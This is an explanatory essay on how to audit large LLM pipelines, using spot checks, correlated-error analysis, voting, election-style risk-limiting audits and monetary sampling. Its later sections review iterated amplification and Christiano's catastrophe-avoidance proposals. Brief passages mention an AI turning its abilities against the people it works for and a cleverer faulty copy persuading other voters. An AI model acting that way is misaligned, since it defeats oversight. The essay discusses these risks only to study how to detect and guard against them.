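The lawyers won't know r in advance, and 30 folders are too few to estimate it well. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a customary minimum of about 50 groups, below which the standard calculation tends to understate the uncertainty. Drawing single contracts avoids the problem and should take little extra work, since the files are already on a computer.

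### What one run says about the next

Suppose the buyer wants to use the same software on another company's contracts. The bound from the spot check covers only the finished run. To estimate errors in the next run, the lawyers have to treat this run's contracts as a sample from a wider population, as Miller does with test questions. How much they can learn then depends on how many separate causes of error this run could have exposed.

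Suppose the 100,000 contracts come from 40 templates, and the model reads each template either always correctly or always wrongly. The lawyers check every contract and find no errors. They now know that this run's error rate is zero, but they have seen only 40 templates, so the model could still misread up to about 7 per cent of new ones. Even that figure assumes that the new templates are drawn at random from the same population as the old ones. The share of contracts that use each template can also change. A form used for one contract in 500 here may be used for a third of the next company's contracts.

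A run is a single observation of any cause that all its calls share, such as the model version or the wording of the instruction. If the supplier replaces the model with a new version before the next job, 100,000 correct answers from the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

### A thousand slips or one bad template

Random checks are as likely to find an error when 1,000 errors are scattered as when all 1,000 come from a single template. The two cases differ in how the errors affect the total and how easily the lawyers can repair them.

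If 1,000 errors of $1 million each are unrelated and equally likely to be too high or too low, most of them cancel, and the net error is typically about √1,000 × $1 million, or $32 million. If the model misses the clause in all 1,000 contracts on one form, the total is $1 billion short. Even a correlation of 0.01 between any two errors raises the typical net error from $32 million to about $105 million, because the design effect for 1,000 errors is about 11.

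Errors also cancel only if they go in both directions. If a thousand unrelated errors each omit a $1 million clause, the total is again $1 billion short. Most errors in a search for rare clauses are likely to be omissions, so the buyer should expect little cancelling even without a shared cause.

Using several models does not make errors cancel if the models err in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, averaging three forecasts reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. The study compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier work, so the comparison is rough. Some of the correlation also reflects events that surprised everyone, which would produce shared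 errors in any group of forecasters.

Template errors are much easier to repair than unrelated ones. In 300 random checks, the lawyers will find about three of the 1,000 errors on average. If all three are on the same supplier's form, a lawyer will probably notice, search the archive for that form, correct the instruction and rerun the thousand calls. If the three are unrelated, she can correct them, but she has no common feature to search for, so the other 997 stay in the total.

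### Sorting the contracts before sampling

If the lawyers suspect that errors follow the template, they can group the contracts by template and draw some at random from every group. This is called stratified sampling. Stevenson explains that it gives a more precise estimate than plain random sampling when items vary much less within groups than between them.

Correlation within groups is an advantage here because the lawyers check contracts from every group. Suppose the contracts fall into 300 groups of equal size, with a correlation r of 0.5 within each, and the lawyers check one contract per group. This multiplies the variance of their estimate by 1 − r, so the 300 checks are as precise as about 600 simple random checks. At the same correlation, auditing 30 whole folders of ten, also 300 contracts, was only as precise as 55 random checks.

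The gain is greatest for small groups. Suppose the archive contains 149 standard forms, and the lawyers put every contract that doesn't use one into a 150th group. One form is used in only 100 contracts, and the model misreads all of them. A plain random sample of 300 contracts has a 26 per cent chance of including at least one of those 100, while checking two contracts from each group, also 300 in total, is certain to include some.

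The drawback of this scheme is that it checks very little of a large group. If the 150th group holds 60,000 contracts and the model gets 1,000 of them wrong, two checks have a 3 per cent chance of finding an error, compared with 95 per cent for a plain sample. A sensible compromise is to take one contract from every group and draw the other 150 from the whole archive. This still catches the misread form and has nearly an 80 per cent chance of finding one of the thousand errors in the large group. If any groups are over-represented in the sample, the lawyers have to weight the results by group size before they estimate the overall error rate.

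Sorting the work into groups before sampling helps only if we guess the cause of the errors correctly. If the errors come from a batch of blurred scans from one office, and that office used all the forms, sorting by form spreads the errors evenly over the groups. A sample in proportion to group size then does about as well as a simple random sample, and one that favours small groups may do worse. Sorting by form also can't help with a misread definition that affects every group.

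### A million steps without an error

Instead of checking a sample of finished calls, a system can make each call several times and choose the answer by vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a system called MAKER, which solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move spoils it. In earlier experiments, leading reasoning models could handle five or six disks before their success rate fell to zero.

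MAKER gives every move to a separate call. The call receives the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and must return the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the next step. It also discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments), because these are more often wrong.

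Let a be the chance that a single vote is right. As a worst case, Meyerson and colleagues assume that all the wrong votes agree on one rival answer. Every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k has a mirror image in which the rival wins by k, and the first is (a/(1 − a))^k times as likely as the second. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

1 / (1 + ((1 − a)/a)^k),

and the chance of getting all s steps right is that number to the power s. If each vote is wrong one time in a thousand, a million steps without voting are certain to fail in practice. With k = 2 the chance of a perfect run is 35 per cent, and with k = 3 it is 99.9 per cent. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting stays affordable on very long tasks.

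To choose a model and a value for k, the team estimated error rates on a random sample of 10,000 steps. This was easy because the fixed strategy determines the right answer to every step, which is not the case for contracts. They picked GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and set k to 3. They also ran the model twice on the 10,000 steps and found that it got no step wrong both times, which they took as a sign that the errors were independent enough for voting to work.

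The full run finished without errors. Voting settled almost all the steps within the first few rounds, and the number of undecided steps then fell steadily to zero. But errors in individual votes were not independent. If they had been independent and equally likely at every step, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. The actual number was much higher, especially when the software tried to repair badly formatted replies and kept the long ones. Discarding those replies removed some of the double errors.

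Step 10,241 took 18 rounds. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from the bottom up, so the last number was the top disk. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model took the first number, disk 14, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it, although disk 2 was on top. Some of these replies wrote disk 13 at the start of the list and others at the end. MAKER counted these as different answers, which split the wrong votes, and the right answer won. If MAKER had compared only the moves, it would have counted these wrong votes together. In the contract run, the question of whether a clause is present has only one wrong answer, so wrong votes would always count together.

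### One hard step in a million

The formula uses one value of a for every step, so a single exception can make its prediction wrong. Suppose that on one step the model is right only 40 per cent of the time and its wrong votes all agree. With k = 3, the right answer wins that step with probability 0.4³/(0.4³ + 0.6³), or 23 per cent, so the whole run can succeed at most 23 per cent of the time, even if the other million steps are perfect. Raising k lowers that chance, because the most likely answer is wrong, and at k = 10 it is below 2 per cent.

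A trial on 10,000 random steps has about a 1 per cent chance (10,000/1,048,575) of including that step. Even if it does, a single call on the step would be right 40 per cent of the time, and a wrong answer would look like any of the ten or so ordinary errors expected in a sample of this size at an error rate of one in a thousand. The hard step raises the average error rate by less than one in a million, which is too little to show up in any realistic estimate of the average.

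The two trial runs are weaker evidence of independence than they seem. At an error rate of one in a thousand, independent errors would produce about 0.01 double errors in 10,000 steps, so finding none was almost certain. By the rule of three, finding none is also compatible with the model always failing on up to about 300 steps of the full puzzle, any one of which would have ruined the run. Only the finished solution shows that there were no such steps. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that one step with an unusually high error rate can make a long task fail, and they suggest varying the wording of the prompt between votes so that one unlucky phrasing doesn't affect them all.

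### When the voters share a misconception

Even rare shared failures limit how much voting can reduce errors. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers who usually err independently but sometimes enter a shared failure state, in which their error rate changes. If the error rate is 10 per cent in normal cases and 80 per cent in the shared state, which occurs in 2 per cent of cases, each worker is wrong 11.4 per cent of the time overall. With independent errors at that rate, a majority of the nine would be wrong in about 0.16 per cent of cases. With the shared state, the majority is wrong in about 2 per cent of cases, almost all of them caused by that state. Adding more workers of the same kind would leave the figure at about 2 per cent.

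A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5 per cent correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote often failed to select the right answer. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

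With only three wrong options, models that err are bound to choose the same one sometimes. The vote also suffered because the weakest models, at under 60 per cent accuracy, counted as much as the best. But unequal ability is not the main explanation, because fifteen independent models with the same average accuracy, about 75 per cent, would reach roughly 98 per cent by majority vote. The questions caused part of the shared failure. A few referred to documents that the models had not received or to rulings from after their training, and one had a faulty answer option. The contract run could have the same problem if a contract depends on a schedule that nobody scanned.

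The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, and Manrique and colleagues knew which model was best only because experts had already supplied the right answers. A buyer without such answers who picks a model more or less blindly could well do worse than the vote.

It would help to know which models tend to make the same mistakes. Manrique and colleagues found that models of similar ability gave similar answers, and that models from the same company did not necessarily do so. But they counted agreement on right answers too, so two strong models will look alike because both are usually right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) counted agreement only on questions that both models got wrong. It still found more agreement between accurate models, and also between models that shared a developer or an underlying design. If that pattern holds, better models will make fewer mistakes but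 share more of them, including with any model that checks their work.

The choice of models can still make a large difference. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) asked models the same difficult science questions five times each and compared the answers in pairs. When at least one of the two answers was wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer in 2 to 47 per cent of comparisons, depending on which of four pairs of models was tested. A low percentage may only mean that one model is much better than the other. For the contract run, the most useful pair would be two equally good models that rarely make the same mistake. The lawyers would need contracts with known answers to find such a pair.

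## Can nearly all the calls be right and the final answer still be wrong?

Even if the lawyers knew that exactly 500 of the 100,000 leaf calls were wrong, they couldn't tell whether the final answer was right, because that depends on how the merge calls combine the leaf outputs. If the buyer asked how many contracts contain the clause, 500 errors can shift the count by at most 500. But a single error can make the answer wrong if the buyer asked whether any contract carries an unlimited penalty.

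*Doing More With Less* (Ek, Blom and colleagues, 2025), a paper on election audits, defines the margin of an election as the smallest number of ballot records that must be wrong for the reported outcome to be wrong. The definition works for any counting rule, so it also applies to model calls. The margin of a run is the smallest number of wrong leaf calls that could make the final answer wrong.

A rate claim supports the answer claim if it implies fewer wrong leaf calls than the margin and the merge calls make no mistakes of their own. With 95 per cent confidence, 300 clean checks rule out 1,000 or more wrong leaf calls, so they support an answer with a margin of 1,000 but not one with a margin of 200.

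### The same outputs, merged six ways

Suppose the run reports that 2,000 contracts contain the clause and that they involve $2 billion in total. The table assumes that every merge call works correctly.

| Question | Merging rule | Fewest wrong leaf calls that could spoil the answer | Are 300 clean checks enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many contracts have the clause, to within 200? | Count | 201 | No, it takes about 1,500 |
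| How much money do they involve, to within $100 million? | Sum | 1 | No |
| Which of them is the largest? | Maximum | 1 | No |
| Does any contract carry an unlimited penalty? (The run found none.) | Any | 1 | No |
| Do more than 1,000 contracts have the clause? | Threshold | 1,000 | Yes |
| What are the main risks in these contracts? | Free-text synthesis | Unknown, possibly 1 | No |

Each wrong leaf call changes a count by one. In the worst case, all the errors go in the same direction, so 300 clean checks show only that the true number is within about 1,000 of the reported count of 2,000.

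For a sum, the size of each error matters as well as the number of errors, as with the missed $400 million supply contract. A small contract can also make the total far too high if a leaf call reads $4 million as $4 billion. A sum therefore has a margin of one unless something limits the figure that each call can return.

One error can also make a maximum wrong, but some of these errors are easy to catch. If the run names the wrong contract because it misread a figure, a lawyer can find the mistake by opening that contract. If the run missed a larger contract, opening the one it named won't reveal the omission. Likewise, a lawyer can confirm a "yes" on the unlimited penalty by reading the contract that the run cites, but a "no" is right only if none of the 100,000 leaf calls missed such a penalty. Certifying a "no" is therefore as hard as certifying that no call is seriously wrong.

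The threshold question is much easier. The true count can be 1,000 or less only if the run raised at least 1,000 false alarms, and 300 clean checks rule that out. The lawyers need even fewer checks if they sample only the 2,000 flagged contracts, which include every false alarm. If at least half of those are false alarms, five random ones will all be genuine only about 3 per cent of the time, so five clean checks are enough. If the run had counted 1,020 contracts, 20 false alarms would change the answer. Ruling those out would take about 14,000 checks across the whole archive, but only about 140 among the flagged contracts.

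The saving depends on which errors matter. If the buyer wants to know whether fewer than 3,000 contracts have the clause, the errors that matter are missed clauses among the other 98,000 contracts, so the lawyers again need about 290 checks.

Yes-or-no answers can also be right when the steps behind them are wrong, so a good record on such questions is weak evidence that the individual calls were right. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, small models judged Go positions on a 4-by-4 board. A position is winning if any move leaves the opponent in a losing one, so an error in one branch of the search need not affect the verdict. A model that wrote out its search as one long text gave the right verdict 96.9 per cent of the time, but backed it with a valid proof only 81.6 per cent of the time. For a recursive model, the figures were 99.2 and 96.9 per cent.

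Nobody knows how to calculate the margin of a free-text synthesis. Misreading a thousand contracts may not change it, but misreading one may if that contract contains the main risk. Ranked-choice elections show how unpredictable merging in several rounds can be. Voters rank the candidates. In each round, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots goes to the voter's next choice.

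In an example from Ek and colleagues, 60 people rank four candidates. Cal drops out first, then Bob, and Dee beats Ali by 30 votes to 26. If one ballot had ranked Cal first instead of Bob, Bob would have dropped out before Cal. Most of Bob's supporters had Cal as their second choice, so Cal would have overtaken Dee, and Ali would have beaten Cal by 41 votes to 19. One wrong ballot could therefore change the result, although Dee's lead in the last round suggested that it would take two.

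Computers can usually work out the margin in a ranked-choice election, although the problem is hard in theory. For some multi-seat elections, researchers have only a lower limit on the margin, and sometimes that limit is zero. A free-text synthesis also has no useful lower limit on its margin, because a merge call can produce a misleading summary of 50 correct outputs.

### Six merge calls in a sample of 300

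The lawyers could test the merge calls by drawing their 300 checks from all 102,041 calls. On average, such a sample contains 294 leaf calls and six merge calls, but 89 per cent of samples contain none of the 40 second-round merge calls or the last call. Those 41 calls can do the most damage because they cover the most contracts. A leaf call covers one contract, a first-round merge call 50, a second-round merge call 2,500 and the last call all 100,000.

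One remedy is to draw calls in proportion to the number of contracts they cover. Every contract passes through one call at each of the four levels, so each level gets the same number of draws, 75 out of 300. The top two levels have only 41 calls between them, so the lawyers would check all of those, along with 75 first-round merge calls and 75 leaf calls.

That makes only 191 checks, but they would take far longer than the original 300 leaf checks. A merged summary can read well with an important item missing, and a lawyer can find the omission only by comparing the summary with all 50 inputs. If a leaf check takes ten minutes and comparing one input with a merged output takes two, a full merge check takes 100 minutes. The 300 leaf checks would then take 50 hours, while the 191 checks would take about 205 hours.

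Even then, the lawyers would have compared each merge call only with its immediate inputs. A second-round merge call has 50 inputs, which together cover 2,500 contracts. If a first-round call drops a note that one contract replaces another, a second-round call that counts both contracts has still handled its own inputs correctly. A lawyer would have to go back two levels to find the mistake.

If the outputs are plain numbers, code can add up the 100,000 leaf outputs again in seconds and show whether the merge calls reached the right total. Text is harder to check, but the lawyers can borrow a principle from accounting. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees US company auditors, warns that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find unrecorded sales, for example, the auditor might start from shipping documents and check that each shipment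 appears in the accounts.

The lawyers can also start from a contract and follow it up through the tree. This works if the instructions say what every merge call must keep, such as any contract worth more than $10 million. For each contract, the lawyer checks the leaf call and then looks for the contract in the three merge outputs above it, which takes 16 minutes on the same assumptions. In 50 hours they could follow 187 contracts drawn at random from those above $10 million. If all 187 reach the final text correctly, then by the rule of three the run misread or lost at most about 1.6 per cent of the contracts above $10 million. This method can find omissions at any level, but to find risks that a merge call invented, the lawyers have to start from the final text and work down.

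### Drawing dollars instead of contracts

Sampling by level doesn't help with the $400 million contract, because uniform sampling within the leaf level still gives it the same chance of being checked as any other. Auditors handle unequal amounts with monetary-unit sampling, which *Learning Sampling in Financial Statement Audits using Vector Quantised Autoencoder Neural Networks* (2020) describes as treating each monetary unit as a sampling unit. The auditor draws random dollars from the recorded total and examines the items that contain them. The method dates back to at least 1973, when Anderson and Teitlebaum explained it to practising accountants in an article listed in the National Academies' *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing*.

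If the supply contract makes up $400 million of the reported $2 billion, each random dollar has a one-in-five chance of landing in it. Fourteen such draws have a better than 95 per cent chance of including the contract, whereas 300 uniform draws from the archive have a 0.3 per cent chance. If 300 random dollars all land in contracts that the model read correctly, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of the reported total is in misread contracts, and therefore that the run has overstated the total by at most $20 million.

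Many errors affect only part of an amount. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) handles these by multiplying each item's share of the total by the fraction of the item that is wrong, and adding up the results. Suppose a contract recorded at $10 million is 0.5 per cent of the total. If the right figure is $6 million, the error is 40 per cent of the contract and 0.2 per cent of the total. The method narrows an interval around the overall misstatement as the audit goes on, and the auditor can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. It can also use an AI system's scores to predict which items are wrong. If the scores are uninformative, the method ends up giving them little weight.

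Shekhar and colleagues point out that an auditor who wants complete certainty should start with the largest item and work down until the rest is too small to matter. If the other 1,999 flagged contracts are worth about $800,000 each and the buyer can tolerate an overstatement of $100 million, the lawyers would have to read nearly 1,900 contracts to be certain. If they accept a 5 per cent risk of missing a larger overstatement, they can pick 59 dollars at random and read only the contracts containing them, provided that none of those contracts turns out to have been misread.

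Auditors combine the two approaches. Under the PCAOB standard, they should examine an item individually if they cannot justify the risk of leaving it to a sample, for instance because an error in that item alone could exceed what they can tolerate. If the tolerance is $100 million, a $2 billion total can contain at most 20 items that large, so the lawyers can read them all and sample the rest.

But a missed clause has a recorded amount of zero, so picking random dollars can never select it. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a manual for audit software, says the method works best when overstatements are more likely than understatements and no items have a value of zero. According to AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition*, auditors usually test zero balances separately. In the contract run, 98,000 contracts have a recorded amount of zero, and the buyer worries mainly about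 what the model missed in them.

The lawyers therefore need to know the contracts' sizes from some source other than the model. Suppose the company's accounts value the 100,000 contracts at $40 billion. The supply contract is 1 per cent of that, so 300 draws weighted by value have a 95 per cent chance of including it, whether or not the model found the clause. Showing that the missed clauses add up to less than $100 million takes more draws. The contracts marked "no clause" are worth about $38 billion, and $100 million is 0.26 per cent of that, so the lawyers would need about 1,140 draws with no missed clause. This is nearly four times their budget, but a uniform sample of the same size could easily miss the one contract that matters.

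Election officials have used a similar method for batches of ballots. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes an audit in Marin County that drew each batch with probability proportional to the largest error it could contain. The county's system couldn't report vote subtotals for some batches, so the auditors had to assume larger possible errors and check a larger sample. *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008) notes that an audit of this kind needs an upper limit on the error in every precinct. An auditor can set such a limit for a merge call that reports a partial total and lists the contracts behind it, because the accounts show how much those contracts are worth, but not for one that returns a paragraph of text.

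### How a few hundred ballots can confirm a winner

In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine random paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they don't get it, they count every ballot by hand. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. Audits like this are the best case for spot checks because a sample can certify the answer itself.

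Take an election between two candidates in which the reported winner leads by a share m of all the ballots. One misread ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, which happens when the machine records a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner. If the reported winner did not really win, at least a share m/2 of the ballots must be misread. Putting m/2 into the calculation behind the rule of three, with the risk limit α in place of 5 per cent, gives the number of matching ballots that the auditors need when the margin is small:

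n ≈ 2 ln(1/α) / m.

With a margin of 1 per cent, this comes to about 460 ballots at a 10 per cent risk limit and 600 at 5 per cent, whatever the size of the electorate. Lindeman and Stark give a slightly more cautious rule that allows for errors in the sample. At a 10 per cent risk limit, it requires 4.8 divided by the margin, or 480 ballots. The number rises to 620 if one ballot in the sample overstated the winner's lead by one vote, and to 1,180 if one overstated it by two. An error that understated the lead reduces the number.

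*Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) cites a planning tool that gives a sample size of around 1,200 ballots for a 1 per cent margin at 5 per cent risk. That is twice the figure from the formula, probably because the tool allows for a few misread ballots.

These numbers are small because the auditors can compare each paper ballot with the machine's record of that ballot. Without such records, they must estimate the vote shares from the sample alone. *DiffSum* (2015) quotes an estimate of 2 ln(1/α)/m² ballots for one audit that works without them. At a 1 per cent margin (m) and 10 per cent risk (α), that is about 46,000 ballots. The contract run keeps the output of every leaf call, so the lawyers can use the kind of audit that needs a smaller sample.

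Auditors in Merced, California, used the procedure in 2011 to check a mayoral election in which the leading candidate was ahead by 194 votes. The county's voting system couldn't report how it had read individual ballots, so the auditors scanned all 7,120 and a doctoral student interpreted the images with his own software. He found the same winner, with a lead of 192 votes, or 2.7 per cent of the ballots. The team posted his readings online before the audit so anyone could confirm that they didn't change afterwards. Four people then each contributed two digits to the number that started the random draw. All 198 ballots in the sample matched the posted readings, which confirmed the winner at a 10 per cent risk limit.

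### Applying the election audit to the contracts

This method suits the question of whether more than 1,000 contracts contain the clause. The run counted 2,000, so the margin is 1,000 wrong leaf calls out of 100,000. In simulations by Ek and colleagues, audits with this margin needed an average of 312 checks when every record was right, 483 when one record in a thousand was wrong, and 1,143 when three in a thousand were. When the error rate was 1 per cent, equal to the margin, the average was 95,137, nearly a full count. Their method assumes that every error favours the reported result, so it can require a full count even when most errors are harmless.

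A result that comes from plain addition is the easiest to audit. *RLAs for 2-Seat STV Elections* (2024) explains that auditors break an outcome into statements such as "Alice received more votes than Bob". They can test any statement that depends only on adding and subtracting tallies, weighted or not. Before drawing a sample, they check that the machine's subtotals add up to the reported result, and the audit cannot go ahead if they don't. Code can check the addition for the clause count, but for the money someone first has to turn outputs such as "twice the annual fee" into numbers. The list of main risks isn't a sum, so it can't be audited this way.

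The auditors also need to know the margin. One ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, but the lawyers need an outside source, such as the company's accounts, to put an upper limit on the error in a contract's dollar figure. When the buyer wants an amount instead of a yes or no, the buyer's tolerance sets the margin, and a narrower tolerance requires more checks. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) considers a contest in Tasmania with a margin of about 0.02 per cent. Checking it at 5 per cent risk would take roughly 16,000 ballots, even if the auditors found no errors and assumed that every earlier round of the count was right. A team that checks only the last merge call similarly assumes that all the calls below it were right.

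Election auditors have paper ballots they can trust and rules for reading them that they settle in advance. The lawyers have the contracts, but some files may be incomplete and some clauses open to dispute.

The auditors also need a reliable list of how many ballots each batch contains. Fuller and colleagues explain that errors in this list can invalidate the audit if they are about as large as the margin. Making the list is often the largest part of the work, and in their model it takes 95 to 99 per cent of the audit time in large states when the margin is moderate.

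For the contract run, the equivalent is a list of all the company's deals, each listed once. Without that list, the run can count amendments as separate deals, as in the earlier example. If half of the 2,000 flagged documents are amendments that restate the other half, only 1,000 deals have the clause, and the answer to the buyer's question is no. Spot checks could easily reveal this, since about half of a random sample of flagged documents would be amendments. But the lawyers would have to check whether each document should count as a separate deal, as well as whether the model read it correctly.

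The software can easily lock in the results before the draw by saving all the leaf outputs. The full hand count is a bigger obstacle. Election officials can correct a wrong result by counting every ballot if the sample raises doubts. At ten minutes each, the lawyers could read all 2,000 flagged contracts in about 330 hours and remove every false alarm they recognise. Searching the other 98,000 for missed clauses would take more than 16,000 hours, so if the sample suggests that the run missed too many, they cannot use a full count to find the right answer.

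## What do amplification proposals ask of the people who check the pieces?

Iterated amplification is meant to train AI for work that people cannot check in full, so it has no equivalent of counting every ballot when an election result is in doubt. A person handles one small step at a time, and the method relies on training to extend that person's judgement to the many steps that no person sees.

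### One round of training

Suppose the goal is a model that can name the main risks in the contract archive. In the design that Christiano and colleagues tested, four processes run side by side:

1. Software draws a question from a prepared collection. A person asks a subquestion that would help, such as which suppliers could leave after a sale, and the current model answers it. After a fixed number of subquestions, the person answers the original question, and the software records every step.
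2. A second model, the human predictor, learns from these records to choose subquestions and combine answers as the person did.
3. The software draws many more questions. The predictor works through them in the person's place, with the main model still answering the subquestions.
4. The main model trains on the resulting answers until it can produce them directly, without splitting the question.

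The main model's replies are random at first, so it can learn only what the person could answer alone. Once it has learned that, the person can use it to answer slightly harder questions, and it learns to answer those too. The finished model answers in one go, without the tree and generally by a method of its own, so nobody can inspect its merge steps as the lawyers can in the contract run.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. A hand-written program took the person's place. Training called that program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, whereas a model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. The amplified model learned almost as quickly as the model trained on correct answers. Because a program did the splitting, the experiments give no evidence about whether people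 can split real questions, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

### What the people never see

The scheme is attractive because it saves human effort, but this also means that people see very little of the work. If a project produced ten million training answers from 24,000 human records, people would have handled 0.24 per cent of the questions, close to the lawyers' 0.3 per cent.

The limits of a spot check therefore apply. Suppose the developers compare the predictor with a person on 300 fresh random questions and find no serious difference. By the rule of three, the predictor goes wrong on at most about 1 per cent of questions drawn in the same way, so it could still get 100,000 of ten million questions wrong. Training is also unlikely to correct rare failures, because a failure on one question in a million will rarely appear in the human records and hardly affects the average that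 training improves.

The bound also covers only the collection that the software draws from, and splitting the task may produce subquestions that look quite different. Christiano and colleagues say the collection must be broad enough to include every subquestion that comes up, and they leave building it to the system's designer. If a question about risk leads to one about Norwegian shipping law, and the collection contains almost nothing on that subject, a good average across the collection gives little assurance about the answer.

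A person in this loop also sees the model's replies without the work behind them. In the shortest-route task, the program could test some replies by checking whether the proposed next point was adjacent to the current one, and it returned a question mark if not. A lawyer who receives the reply "no supplier can leave" has no comparably easy way to test it.

Errors in the replies can then build up. In the experiments, the main model was always a little less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was in turn a little less accurate on questions at one level than the model was on the level below, because the team needed several correct replies to answer each question. If 0.1 per cent of the replies at the lowest level are wrong and every answer needs ten correct replies from the level below, about 1 per cent of answers are wrong one level up, 10 per cent at the next and 63 per cent at the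 third. This assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them spoils the answer above it. Many real questions can still be answered correctly despite some wrong replies, but one wrong reply can spoil the search for a single unlimited penalty.

### Ordinary errors and catastrophes

Paul Christiano, the first author of the amplification paper, wants more than good average performance. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits him with dividing the problem of aligning AI in two. Developers have to give a good training signal even when they can hardly tell a good action from a bad one, and they have to prevent catastrophes. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* quotes Christiano's combined goal of a model that earns a high reward on average and always behaves acceptably. The reward requirement is an average-case guarantee,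 which random samples can support. The requirement that the model always behave acceptably is a worst-case guarantee.

Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people aren't willing to let it happen even once. He scores a system on the probability that it ever causes a catastrophe and the reward it earns if it doesn't. During training, a judge can label any sequence of events as catastrophic, including invented ones, so the developers don't have to wait for a rare situation to turn up in a random sample. Once the system is at work, there is no time to consult the judge.

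With unlimited access to the judge, the developers could run the system in every possible situation before each real task, add any catastrophe they find to the training data as a severe failure, and repeat until none remain. There are too many situations to do this, so Christiano suggests training an adversary, a second model that tries to invent situations in which the system will fail. If the adversary fails to find one N times in a row, the system moves on to a real task.

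If this adversary loses N games, that bounds how often it wins, but the real world may contain a trap it would never produce. Christiano wrote in 2016 that the method had serious problems and wouldn't work alone. In 2018 he illustrated one of these problems with a case where finding the kth failure takes 2^k seconds. The twentieth would take 12 days and the thirtieth 34 years, while new failures would keep appearing in the real world.

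Christiano hopes that a narrower target will help. He mainly wants worst-case guarantees against a model using its abilities against the people it works for, rather than against mistakes such as misreading a contract. The judge would have to recognise when a model is working against people, even if its behaviour looks harmless to a person, so he proposes a judge made up of people and AI that together are more capable than the system in training. The worst-case guarantee therefore depends on amplification having worked up to that point.

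Real trials are of limited use because, as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out, nobody can safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how relevant the results are. These tests may all miss the same problems, which would make their results harder to combine than if they were independent.

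### Three copies and a vote

Christiano proposed reliability amplification in 2016 to address the build-up of errors. Suppose a copy of the model gets a decision badly wrong 1 per cent of the time. If an answer combines ten such decisions and any bad one ruins it, the answer is bad about 10 per cent of the time. To prevent this, three copies discuss each decision, each proposes an action, and each votes for all the proposals it finds acceptable. The software picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

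Two or three bad copies can win the vote, but if failures are independent, that happens in only 0.03 per cent of cases. Exactly one copy is bad in 2.9 per cent of cases, so the vote's reliability depends mostly on whether the two good copies recognise the bad proposal. If they can't, it wins a third of the time, and the vote is no better than using a single copy.

| How often a lone bad copy wins | Bad decisions after the vote | Bad answers when ten decisions combine |
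|---|---|---|
| One time in three (pure chance) | 1.0% | 9.7% |
| One time in ten | 0.32% | 3.2% |
| Never | 0.03% | 0.3% |

The error rate in the middle row is below 10 per cent, but the answer is still less reliable than the single copy was. A round of voting and combining leaves the error rate above the initial 1 per cent unless the lone bad copy wins less than about one time in 42. Voting twice, with three groups of three copies, brings the middle row back to roughly 1 per cent but takes nine times as much computation. Even when good copies always recognise a bad proposal, the scheme lowers the error rate only if it starts below about 3.5 per cent. Christiano thought it quite plausible, though not certain, that a workable combination exists. If it doesn't, he wrote, cascading failures could be fatal to the plan to build a strong system out of weak ones.

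Good copies can also fail to outvote a bad one because they disagree among themselves. In Christiano's example, a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. If the copies with good answers can't settle on one of them, the error rate never drops below 1 per cent. For a job with many steps, the copies also need a shared plan. Without one, only the copy whose first step wins knows how to continue. If the bad copy is much cleverer than the others, it can persuade them.

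The calculation assumes that failures are random and that any copy could fail on any question. Voting can't correct a mistake that every copy makes, such as misreading one supplier's form. Christiano treats failures that depend on the question as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification.

Watts and Sokol describe a similar procedure for today's language models in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. Several models vote on whether an output is acceptable. If too few approve, the system generates a new output and they vote again. Watts and Sokol estimate failure rates from data on the application and choose the cheapest settings that should meet a target failure rate. If every checker approves an output that contains an error, the error would pass at any setting.

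### When no single mistake does lasting harm

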